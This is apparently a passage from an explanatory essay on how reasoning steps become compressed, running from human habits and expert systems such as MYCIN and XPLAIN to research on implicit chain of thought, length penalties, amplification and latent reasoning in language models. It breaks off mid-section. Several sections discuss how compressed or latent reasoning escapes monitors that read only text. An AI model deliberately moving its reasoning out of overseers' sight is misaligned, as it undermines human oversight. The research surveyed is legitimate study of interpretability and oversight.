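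### Shortcuts that outlast their usefulness

A trainee can ask a surgeon to fill a gap in an explanation, but a person who relies on a habit may not notice the gap. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with water-jar problems. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100).

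After several problems that could be solved by the same method, Luchins gave people jars holding 15, 39 and 3 units and asked them to measure 18. The practised method works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but adding 15 and 3 is much easier. Many people used the long method anyway. When Luchins told them "Don't be blind", more than half found the short one, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Another problem gave jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and asked for 25. The practised method gives 42 here, so the solver has to notice that 28 − 3 is enough. Luchins treated the time people took on this problem as one measure of how mechanical their thinking had become.

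People could presumably still recite the steps of the long method, but with practice they had stopped comparing different ways of combining the jars first. Soar's chunks can lose a similar comparison when they leave out the rules that rank an agent's options.

Crooks and McNeil gave people between 0 and 40 practice problems of the first kind and found that flexibility declined steadily as the number rose. Luchins had thought, from informal observation, that extra practice made no difference.

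The habit can also distort what experts believe about their own thinking. Scientific American describes experiments in which master chess players had to find the fastest checkmate on a board with two solutions. One was the smothered mate, a famous pattern that takes five moves here, and the other took three. Once players had seen the smothered mate, they seemed unable to find the quicker solution, but they found it when the researchers moved a bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

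Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked expert players' eyes during this kind of task. After finding the familiar solution, the players reported that they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the parts of the board that mattered for the familiar one. The players may have been sincere. Ericsson and Simon say that people often do not attend to where they are looking. On their account, the players could report what they were trying to do but had to guess what they were examining. The researchers could correct the report only because they had a separate record of eye movements.

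*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) confirmed that a familiar solution draws players' attention. But when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. People may therefore abandon a shortcut when it fails badly, but can keep using it without question when it still gives a passable answer.

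### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

An expert system's rules are open to anyone who can read them, so such systems might seem free of these problems. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. It could also explain why it asked a question. If it asked whether a patient's defences against infection were weakened, the user could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again showed the goal behind that rule, and the user could continue until the chain reached the organisms that might be causing the disease.

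William Clancey, a member of the project, wanted to use the same rules to teach medical students and found that they were poor teaching material. His analysis first appeared in 1983. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version, uses this rule to show how much a rule can leave out:

IF the patient is less than 8 years old, THEN do not prescribe tetracycline.

The rule had puzzled him since his first months on the project. As Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls, he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The missing explanation runs as follows:

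1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug is deposited in the child's growing bones, through a process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The physician should therefore avoid the drug.

One MYCIN rule contained only the child's age and the conclusion, without the steps between them. That is enough for most patients, because those steps are the same every time.

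The omission matters when a physician has a reason to break the rule. Suppose a seven-year-old has a life-threatening infection, and tetracycline is the only available drug likely to cure it. A physician who knows only that the rule forbids the drug cannot tell what would happen if they gave it. The rule would have the same wording if tetracycline poisoned young children or did not work in them, and in either case the physician would have to look for something else. Because the drug's main harm is actually to the teeth, the physician can reasonably accept that harm to save the child's life.

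Clancey also describes a form of meningitis, normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley, that began to appear in San Francisco Bay Area patients who had not been to the valley. Unusual winds had carried the organism to them. A physician who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN's rules, which associated patients' circumstances with diseases, could not account for them.

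Some of MYCIN's conditions could also mislead a reader about their purpose. One rule linked alcoholism to certain bacteria, but only if the patient was over 17. The age condition was meant to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but a reader could mistake it for a medical finding. The numbers attached to conclusions were similarly ambiguous. A value of 0.4 for an organism could reflect how likely it was, how serious it would be to leave it untreated, or a mixture of the two.

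A rule can therefore be correct and readable without giving the reason it holds. The tetracycline rule leads to the right prescription for ordinary patients, and anyone can see when it applies, but it doesn't help a physician decide when to make an exception. Overseers lose written steps when a model's reasoning becomes compressed, and a tool that extracted a readable rule from the network might not fully replace them. It would show what the model does in a given situation, but overseers might still not know why, or when the rule should not be followed.

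When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, and when they did find reasons, they were slow and tentative. Clancey doubts that MYCIN's physicians once reasoned through chelation and later compressed that reasoning into a rule. Some may have learned the rule without ever learning the mechanism. Unlike a Soar chunk, which always comes from steps the system carried out, a person's shortcut may never have had intermediate steps for an interview to recover.

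Even a useful explanation may be false. Medical students remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose, although biologists have discredited this explanation. The teacher also has to decide where an explanation should stop. Each step in the tetracycline chain has causes of its own, and tracing them soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds.

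Clancey wanted MYCIN to keep the reasons alongside the rules, available when someone needed them. He did not think the program should have worked through all these steps, because many of them cannot be observed in a patient, and a student who always reasons from the mechanism of a disease will diagnose slowly. When his group later reorganised MYCIN's knowledge for a successor, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules were for.

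### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

Programmers usually know why they write each part of an expert system, but the finished program can work without containing that knowledge. Swartout (1983) therefore built XPLAIN, a system that wrote the program and recorded how it did so.

Swartout's test case was an adviser on digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous dose. An earlier version, developed at MIT, could translate its own code into English, stating for example that it would set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10. A user who asked why the program requested the calcium level was told only that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium. During informal trials in 1979, a user asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction in the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which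 can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

XPLAIN started from two separate collections of knowledge. One described causes and effects in the body, and the other contained general methods for treating patients. It wrote the part of the program that guards against an overdose in these stages:

1. It began with the goal of administering digitalis and divided it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning.
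2. For that goal it selected a general method: if a patient has a condition that can cause the same dangerous change as too much of the drug, reduce the dose.
3. It searched the causal facts for conditions that fitted. High calcium and low potassium both did. Each makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, as excess digitalis does, and this can lead to a fatal loss of rhythm.
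4. It wrote a check for each condition. Before arranging for a patient with both to receive two reductions, it confirmed that neither condition caused the other and that their effects added up.

XPLAIN stored the resulting tree of goals, together with the facts it had used at each point. When a user asked why the program had asked for the potassium level, XPLAIN could trace the question back through the tree and give the causal explanation. If the program asked about calcium next, XPLAIN pointed out the similarity and left out the parts it had already explained. It could also show the arithmetic, such as multiplying a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20 for a patient with high calcium. A physician who saw only that multiplication could not tell from it why the dose was reduced, just as a reader of the tetracycline rule could not tell the reason for the rule.

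The need for a derivation also exposed a mistake. The older program treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as another condition that made patients sensitive to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. Its English explanation listed a "factor of reduction" of 0.67 among several record-keeping steps, which only hinted at a lower dose and gave no medical reason for it. When Swartout tried to derive the reduction in XPLAIN, myxedema failed a test requiring its effects to add to those of the other conditions. He returned to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, but does not make the heart more sensitive. The correction therefore belonged in the part of the program that calculates how quickly the drug leaves the body.

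Soar's record of how it formed a chunk also preserves a derivation, but only back to the rules that people wrote. If one of those were the tetracycline rule, the record would contain nothing about teeth. XPLAIN could trace a derivation further back because its developers had to state the causal facts separately, but it had no support for those facts, such as the studies behind them. It also had no derivation for the numerical weights the program needed, which the developer supplied. XPLAIN had reproduced only major portions of the older program, and it could not explain some of its own checks, including one for whether the effects of two conditions were additive.

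Swartout considered whether a system could instead work backwards from a finished program to the reasons for it. Researchers could then have explained programs that weren't designed to be explained. He concluded that the system would need much the same medical knowledge as XPLAIN, and that its answers could be ambiguous because the same code might fit more than one line of reasoning.

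## How training moves written steps into a network's weights

A neural network doesn't keep a record of reasons, as XPLAIN does, or its old rules, as Soar and ACT-R do. If a model stops writing the intermediate results 282 and 1410 before answering 1692, an inspector has no new rule to compare with the old method.

Written steps can disappear by three routes. Developers may deliberately train a model to answer without them, which is internalisation. They may simply want shorter, cheaper text, and reward it with a length penalty. Or they may reward nothing but correct answers and find that the model writes less anyway. With x for the question, z for the written steps and y for the correct answer, the objectives are:

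| Route | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Internalisation | The probability of y given x alone, after earlier training that used z |
| Length pressure | Correctness, minus a charge for the length of z |
| Absorption | Correctness |

### Multiplication without written products

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, drew on Anderson's idea that people compile deliberate reasoning into automatic thinking. A chain of thought runs "horizontally", from one token to the next. They wanted the same work to run "vertically", from one layer to the next, within the network. Their method uses a teacher that writes out partial products, a student that gives only the answer, and a third network called an emulator:

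1. The researchers record the teacher's activations while it writes its steps. They pick one vector per layer, taking early steps from the lower layers and late steps from the higher ones. They then insert these vectors into the student and train it to produce the answer from them.
2. They train the emulator to predict the same vectors from the question alone, by minimising the squared distance between its vectors and the teacher's.
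3. They connect the emulator to the student and train the pair on final answers.

The second stage is harder when a problem has several good solutions. If a teacher sometimes writes 30 + 25 and sometimes 25 + 30, the emulator's best single prediction is an average that matches neither, so for word problems the researchers let it choose among several predictions. In the third stage, the vectors no longer have to match the teacher's, and the researchers note that the pair may gradually develop a different method from the teacher's.

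GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, reached 96% accuracy on five-digit by five-digit multiplication this way. It reached 2% when trained only on questions and answers.

Six months later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found that they could do without the teacher and the emulator. They start with a model that writes all its steps and delete the steps a few tokens at a time, training it further after each deletion. If s is the number of tokens deleted so far and m the number in the full chain, training minimises

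−log P(y, z₍s+1₎ … z₍m₎ | x)

At s = 0 this is ordinary training on worked solutions. At s = m the steps have gone and only the answer remains. The model writes its digits in reverse order, which makes them easier to predict, so for 47 × 36 the schedule would look like this:

| Tokens deleted | What the model writes before its answer, 2 9 6 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 8 2 + 0 1 4 1 |
| 1 | 8 2 + 0 1 4 1 |
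| 3 | + 0 1 4 1 |
| 6 | 4 1 |
| 8 | nothing |

After one deletion, the model has to start with the 8 in 282. To get that digit right, it needs the 4 carried from 7 × 6 = 42, even though it no longer writes the 2 from 42. Each later deletion makes the model do a little more of the calculation without writing it down.

Every deletion changes the objective abruptly and can destabilise training, so the researchers reset the optimiser's running statistics each time. They also delete extra tokens ahead of schedule in about 2% of cases, which gives the model some practice at the next stage. On seven-digit multiplication, accuracy was lower when they deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of eight, and when they deleted from the end of the chain instead of the beginning.

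These are the results for GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million weights:

| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher and emulator | 97% | 10% | not tested | not tested |
| Gradual deletion | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

A written solution to a nine-digit problem takes about 246 tokens, and the model that skips them is 11 times faster. It cannot have memorised the products, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers and it trained on about 808,000. The network learned something that works for numbers not in its training data, whereas Soar's chunk for 47 × 36 covers only that pair, and production compilation only makes rules more specific.

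The network trained only on answers is the same size as the one that succeeded, and both write nothing before answering. GPT-2 Small therefore had enough layers to do nine-digit multiplication without writing out the steps, but it could not learn to do so from the answers alone. It had to train on written steps first.

GPT-2 Small could not internalise the whole chain of steps for eleven-digit multiplication. It kept an accuracy above 70% at four times the normal speed when the researchers deleted part of the text, but its accuracy fell to zero when they deleted all of it. Results were also weaker on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 68% of them with written steps, 51% after gradual deletion and 38% after training on answers only. Phi-3 solved 74%, 31% and 28% respectively, so gradual deletion gained it only three percentage points over training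 on answers only.

Later researchers have tried to close this gap. Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) found in *LoRi* that a model's activations during written reasoning vary along relatively few directions. They train the student to match the teacher's overall pattern of activations along those directions. On mathematical benchmarks with Llama and Qwen models, they report accuracy approaching that of written reasoning, with the clearest gains on hard problems with many steps.

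### Distilling slow methods into direct answers

A chain of thought is one way to get a better answer from extra text. A developer can also have a model rephrase the question first, or split a judgement into parts and combine the results. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to give the answers such methods produce without writing the extra text, using Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. The title uses psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1).

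The model first answers a set of questions by the slow method, usually several times each. The researchers keep an answer only if it is consistent, for example if most attempts agree, so nobody has to supply the correct answers. They then throw away the intermediate text and train the model to give the answer immediately. Training minimises −log P(y′ | x), where x is the question and y′ is the answer that the slow method settled on.

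| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking a coin through a series of flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia questions with a misleading opinion added | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Agreeing with people on which of two replies is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

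In several rows the student does better than its teacher. Filtering explains some of this, since accuracy on the letter task was 87.5% without it. Practice also explains some of it, since training the model on its own filtered direct answers, without the slow method, raised accuracy from 30% to 69.5%.

The loss of visible steps is clearest when a model compares two replies. Under the slow method, it lists criteria, scores each reply on them and averages the scores, using about 2,100 tokens. After distillation, it writes four tokens. Its verdicts agree with people's more often and depend less on the order of the replies, but a reader can no longer see the criteria.

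Distillation failed completely on school mathematics. Yu and colleagues suggest that these problems need a different kind of reasoning from the other tasks. Their training conditions were also much harder than in Deng, Choi and Shieber's gradual-deletion experiments, which used 378,000 examples. Yu and colleagues had only 7,461, about 43% of them with wrong answers, and removed all the written steps at once. The failure is therefore better evidence against this training method than against internalising mathematics in general, although even with gradual deletion, Mistral was 17 percentage points less accurate than it was with written steps.

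### Learning to skip steps

People often skip steps long before they stop writing them down altogether. Someone solving A × B × x × C = D / F for x might first divide both sides by C, then by A, then by B. With practice, they divide by two of the letters at once.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, point out that people have reasons to skip steps, such as saving time or effort, that a language model lacks. They used instructions to make a model do it. Their task, based on a design by Blessing and Anderson, was algebra with unfamiliar symbols in place of the usual ones. They trained the model on full solutions, each with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps", and then asked it to solve the same problems in one or two fewer steps. At first it got only 8% right with one step fewer and 3% with two. They added the correct short solutions to the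 full ones, trained again, and repeated the cycle five times. Eventually the model got over 90% of the shortened solutions right.

The researchers then trained ordinary models on the mixed solutions, without telling them how many steps to take. Llama 2's average number of steps fell from 3.2 to 2.4 on algebra, where its accuracy stayed above 99%, and from 2.9 to 1.5 on addition. Its accuracy also rose from 86% to 91% on algebra problems with more variables than those in training, and from almost nothing to only 14% on additions where one number was longer than any in training.

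In the algebra task, no one specified which steps the model should skip. In the other two tasks, addition and following a list of turns to find a final direction, the model did not use fewer steps when asked until the researchers gave it examples of shortened solutions. People therefore partly determined how those solutions were compressed.

### Paying for shorter reasoning

Developers shorten chains of thought mainly to save compute. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that the usual outcome reward is the same whether a model reaches a correct answer in 50 tokens or 2,000, so it doesn't discourage the model from writing thousands.

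Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, changed the reward. A wrong answer still earns 0. A correct answer earns

1 − α·σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same question, so the model is not penalized more on a hard question just because it needs long reasoning. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

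Suppose α = 0.2 and a model's correct answers to a question average 4,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,000.

- A correct answer of 3,000 tokens is one standard deviation below the mean. σ(−1) is 0.27, so the reward is 1 − 0.2 × 0.27 ≈ 0.95.
- A correct answer of 5,000 tokens is one standard deviation above it. σ(1) is 0.73, so the reward is 1 − 0.2 × 0.73 ≈ 0.85.

However long it is, a correct answer earns more than 0.8 here, so the model never does better by being brief and wrong.

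Training compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts. If the model makes only these two attempts, the short answer scores 0.09 higher than the long one, so the short answer becomes more likely and the long one less likely. If the model also makes a third attempt that is wrong, each correct answer scores above the average of the other two attempts, the short one by 0.52 and the long one by 0.38. Training therefore still encourages long correct reasoning on problems that the model sometimes gets wrong. On problems it always gets right, length is the only thing left to improve, so the pressure to drop steps is clearest there.

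Arora and Zanette trained two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for only 100 reinforcement learning steps, with a penalty on length weighted by α. At α = 0.1, the larger model, with 7 billion weights, shortened its responses from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 on MATH, a set of difficult problems, and lost 1% in accuracy. At α = 0.2, it went from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 on the AIME mathematics competition and lost 2%. Responses to easy problems shrank most. Compared with the same training without the length penalty, α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K but only 22% fewer on AIME. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote more than a page, and the retrained one answered within a few tokens.

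With a stronger penalty (α = 0.4), length fell so fast that the model apparently could not adapt, and accuracy dropped further. Many training programs divide each reward difference by the spread of the rewards, which can accidentally have the same effect. When every attempt is correct, the spread is proportional to α, so α cancels out and even a mild penalty acts at full strength. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers tried this division.

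Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, use a cruder rule. A correct answer earns 1 if it appears within a fixed number of tokens and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 4,000, the 3,000-token answer above would earn 1, and the 5,000-token answer would earn nothing, just like a mistake. There is no reward for going from 3,000 tokens to 1,000, so the researchers lower the limit in rounds, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the results were:

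| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The second and third models are better evidence of how shortening affects accuracy. The first had never been through reinforcement learning, so the extra training probably improved its accuracy while the limit shortened its output. A length reward like the one used for Kimi, a Chinese reasoning model, gave the first model similar accuracy but somewhat longer output than the limit did.

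Responses also became shorter on other kinds of problems. After pruning on mathematics alone, the first model went from 10,072 tokens to 4,639 on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with no loss of accuracy. On competition problems, the same model still averaged 5,631 tokens, well over the 2,000-token limit it had trained with.

A model can write shorter reasoning without moving any steps into its weights. If it used to check 1692 three times and now checks it once, it has dropped a repetition. An intermediate result is missing only if the model stops writing 282. Hou and colleagues had GPT-4o label each piece of the reasoning before and after pruning. After pruning, a smaller share went to rechecking, exploring alternatives and restating the final answer, and a larger share went to calculation and the use of known theorems. Words of hesitation such as "wait" became much rarer. Moderate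 length pressure on these models seems to have removed mostly repetition, but it also removed some self-checking, which the researchers accept may reduce accuracy somewhat.

Since then, developers have found ways to shorten reasoning further without losing as much accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that the losses came from poor optimisation, not from the simplicity of the penalty. With better training and only a length cut-off as the penalty, their team at NVIDIA reduced output by over 70% and beat the accuracy of earlier methods. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes other variants. Some adjust the penalty as accuracy changes, some train the model to hit a length stated in the prompt, and one limits the reward for brevity to stop reasoning from collapsing early in training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with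 Discounted Reinforcement Learning* uses a discount on delayed rewards, which works like a small penalty for every token.

### Shorter reasoning that nobody asked for

Arora and Zanette also ran their training with α set to zero, which leaves only the reward for correct answers. Responses on MATH and AIME still got shorter. They suggest this may be because the models had learned by copying a stronger model's text and had never had reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too easy. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this effect is common, especially early in training.

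*When More Is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) gives a more general explanation. As a chain of thought gets longer, accuracy first rises and then falls. The best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

The explanation is that splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds chances to go wrong. With an error rate of 1.6% per step, a chain of 24 steps is only 68% accurate. A stronger model can do more within each step, so it is most accurate with fewer steps. To add 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7, a weaker model might write all six partial sums (3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and 28), while a stronger one might write only 10 and 28.

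In a 2025 preprint, Wu and colleagues had each Qwen2.5 model they tested write 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 hard mathematics problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, was most accurate when it used 14 steps, and the largest, with 72 billion, was most accurate when it used four. Thirty problems is a small sample, and models of different sizes can differ in more than capability. In a better-controlled test, the researchers trained small networks that differed only in their number of layers. The deeper networks again did best with fewer steps than the shallower ones.

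The preprint also follows individual models as they are trained on correctness alone. A Qwen model learning to solve programming problems wrote less as its accuracy rose. A small network could work through a sum with 24 additions in 5, 6, 8, 12 or 24 steps. During training it came to favour the five-step chain, which was right 96% of the time, compared with 68% for the 24-step chain.

This is the closest evidence so far that ordinary training compresses reasoning, since nobody rewarded brevity. But the small network had already practised all five lengths before reinforcement learning began, so the reward led it to choose a short method it already knew and did not necessarily teach it to do more computation within its layers. Similarly, the comparison between models of different sizes shows that a more capable model needs fewer written steps, but not that a particular step moved from the text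 into the weights.

Theoretical work is consistent with this. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) finds that the best length for a chain of thought is inversely proportional to the number of the task's underlying dimensions that the model's activations capture, so a model that captured twice as many would need a chain half as long. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (Gan, Hao and Liu, 2025) compares writing a chain of thought to fitting a statistical model, which can have too little detail or too much, and derives a best length in between.

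Reinforcement learning can also lengthen reasoning. Models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 developed their long chains of reasoning through it, and a weak model facing hard problems may well do better by writing more. According to Wu and colleagues, rewarding only correct answers moves a model towards its best length, whether its reasoning starts out too short or too long. That length falls for any given task as the model improves, then rises again if developers move on to harder tasks.

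Some evidence suggests that training on long reasoning also improves short answers. In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues report that large reasoning models can solve hard problems almost as briefly as models that answer directly, and more accurately. The performance of ordinary language models collapsed when they had to rely on their own reasoning in this way. One would expect this difference if training had moved some of the written work into the weights, although reasoning models may differ from ordinary ones in other ways.

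### When each round builds on the last

Soar can build a chunk out of earlier chunks, and training can build on earlier results in a similar way. A slow process produces good answers, and a fast process learns to give them directly. The fast process then becomes part of a longer slow process, which produces better answers to learn from.

Game-playing programs made this cycle famous. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber called it expert iteration in 2017 and applied it to the board game Hex. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same idea the same year for chess, shogi and Go. Its network looks at a position and immediately outputs two things: a probability p for each move, and an estimate v of who will win. A search then explores possible continuations, using p to decide which moves to try and v to judge the positions they lead to. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.3,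 0.5 and 0.2. The search runs 800 times and tries them 600, 160 and 40 times, which gives improved probabilities π of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

(r − v)² − Σ π log p

where r is the final result of the game and the sum runs over the possible moves. The first term improves the forecast, and the second pulls the network's first impression towards the conclusion of the search. At the next visit to a similar position, the search starts from the better first impression and can spend its effort further ahead. The continuations that it examined do not survive as a list. The network keeps only their effect on p and v.

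Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a version for questions that people cannot easily answer or check alone. In the amplification stage, a person breaks a question into parts, puts the parts to copies of an AI assistant, and combines the replies. In the distillation stage, a new assistant learns to give the combined answer directly:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

Here H is the person and Aₙ is the assistant after n rounds. In one round, the person might ask the assistant for 47 × 6 and 47 × 30 and add the replies. The next assistant answers 47 × 36 directly, and the person can use that answer as a single step in pricing an order. Christiano intended this as a method of oversight. The person sees the parts of the question while producing the answers that the new assistant learns from, even though the new assistant won't write those parts out. The oversight therefore depends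 largely on whether distillation preserves what the person checked.

In language models, the step-skipping experiments by Liu and colleagues come close to this cycle, since each model is trained on the previous model's shorter solutions. But the experiments kept using the same problems, while the full cycle would use the steps saved by skipping to attempt longer problems. Yu and colleagues suggest this when they write that a system that distils the tasks it has mastered could use its slow reasoning on those it cannot yet do well.

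Overseers who watched only the length of the text could therefore miss repeated compression. If each round halved the number of written steps a task needs, and developers then moved to tasks twice as long, the model would keep writing, say, 1,000 steps per task. After five rounds, each step would replace 32 of the original ones.

### Steps in sequence, but not in words

All these routes reduce the number of written steps, and complete internalisation leaves only the forward passes that produce the answer. Continuous latent reasoning keeps a sequence of intermediate steps but does not express them in words. The best-known example is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024.

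A Coconut model takes its last activations directly as its next input instead of first turning them into a token. For 47 × 36, one pass might produce a vector that encodes 282, the next 1410, and a third the total, although the model doesn't have to divide the work this way. Coconut can go through all its layers again for each latent step, whereas GPT-2 Small after gradual deletion has to do the multiplication in the layers it passes through as it writes the answer. Coconut has not learned to take fewer steps, but a monitor that reads only text can't see the latent ones.

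Coconut's training resembles gradual deletion, except that it replaces each written step with a latent one. Later methods differ mainly in how closely they supervise those latent steps. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), Coconut trains them only through the final answer, while a method called CODI trains them to imitate a teacher's reasoning as a whole. SIM-CoT gives each latent step its own training signal, which makes training more stable.

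Instability has been a practical obstacle. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that the performance of Coconut and a related method fell when they were tried on a billion-weight model with a set of hard arithmetic problems, possibly because the model reasoned poorly to begin with. On a task of finding flaws in stories, the paper's own latent method, LiteReason, combined with a length penalty was more accurate and more efficient than either alone.

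## What becomes of an intermediate step inside the network

A Coconut model still has a slot for each intermediate result, even if nobody can read its contents. After gradual deletion, GPT-2 Small has no such slots and outputs 1692 immediately after 47 × 36. The text doesn't show whether the model still computes 282 and 1410 along the way.

There are three possible outcomes for a step that has disappeared from the text:

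- The network still computes it as a latent step. The value 282 exists somewhere in the activations, and the answer depends on it.
- Another method replaces it. The network might compute 50 × 36 = 1800 and subtract 108, in which case 282 never occurs.
- A stored association makes it unnecessary. The network goes from some feature of the question directly to the answer, like a person who remembers that 47 × 36 is 1692.

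Only in the last two cases has the step disappeared from the computation as well as from the text.

Researchers have two main ways to tell these outcomes apart. A probe is a simple formula, trained separately to predict a value such as 282 from the network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not be using it. An intervention changes the activations partway through a forward pass. If researchers could replace 282 with 292 and the model then answered 1702, that would be strong evidence that the answer depended on the step. Activation patching, a common form of intervention, replaces activations with ones copied from a run on a slightly different question.

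### Digit products in a two-layer network

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied what remains in a network after the written steps are gradually deleted from its training examples. They trained a two-layer network this way to multiply four-digit numbers, and it got every test problem right without writing any steps. When trained on answers alone, the same network and a twelve-layer one each got about 1% right.

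To see what they looked for, it helps to work out 47 × 36 one digit at a time, from the right:

| Digit of the answer | Products of single digits | Carried in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The running sum contains everything the network needs at each point. Its last digit is the digit to write, and the remaining digits are the carry.

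In the successful network, each first-layer attention head (a component that brings in information from other tokens) reads one digit from each number and stores a code for that pair at the current position in the text. When the network is about to write a digit of the answer, the second layer reads from the earlier positions that hold the pairs it needs. Bai and colleagues trained probes to predict the running sum from the second layer. The probes were much more accurate on this network than on the one that had failed.

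The network therefore still seems to work in steps, but they may not be the steps it once wrote out. Its training examples contained products like 282 and 1410, whereas the method the researchers traced uses products of single digits, such as 42 and 21. The researchers probed for running sums, not for numbers like 282. Someone who searched the activations only for the written steps might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the network had memorised its answers.

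The evidence that the running sums cause the answer is indirect, because nobody altered a running sum inside the successful network to see whether the answer changed. Instead, the researchers changed single digits of a question and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful network, each change affected all the answer digits it should. They also trained a new network with an added penalty whenever its second layer failed to predict the running sum, and it reached 99% accuracy without seeing a written solution. This shows that learning to compute running sums can make multiplication learnable.

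Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to the distance between digits that have to be combined. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this explanation, arguing that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a line. If the products of digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each operation needs only its neighbours, and a model with 321 weights is enough. In both accounts, multiplication has intermediate results, but which of them are easy for a network to compute may depend on how the problem is presented.

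Theory also supports the idea that steps can move from the text into the layers. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a simpler task, deciding whether a set of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. One can combine the digits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. With eight digits, a model that writes its steps has to produce seven results one after another. After internalisation, the network still computes all seven, but each layer handles a whole round of pairs at once, so three layers are enough.

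### Texas and preeclampsia

A two-layer network trained on one task is very different from a commercial chatbot. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for latent steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a person would probably complete by first thinking of Texas. The model continued with "Austin".

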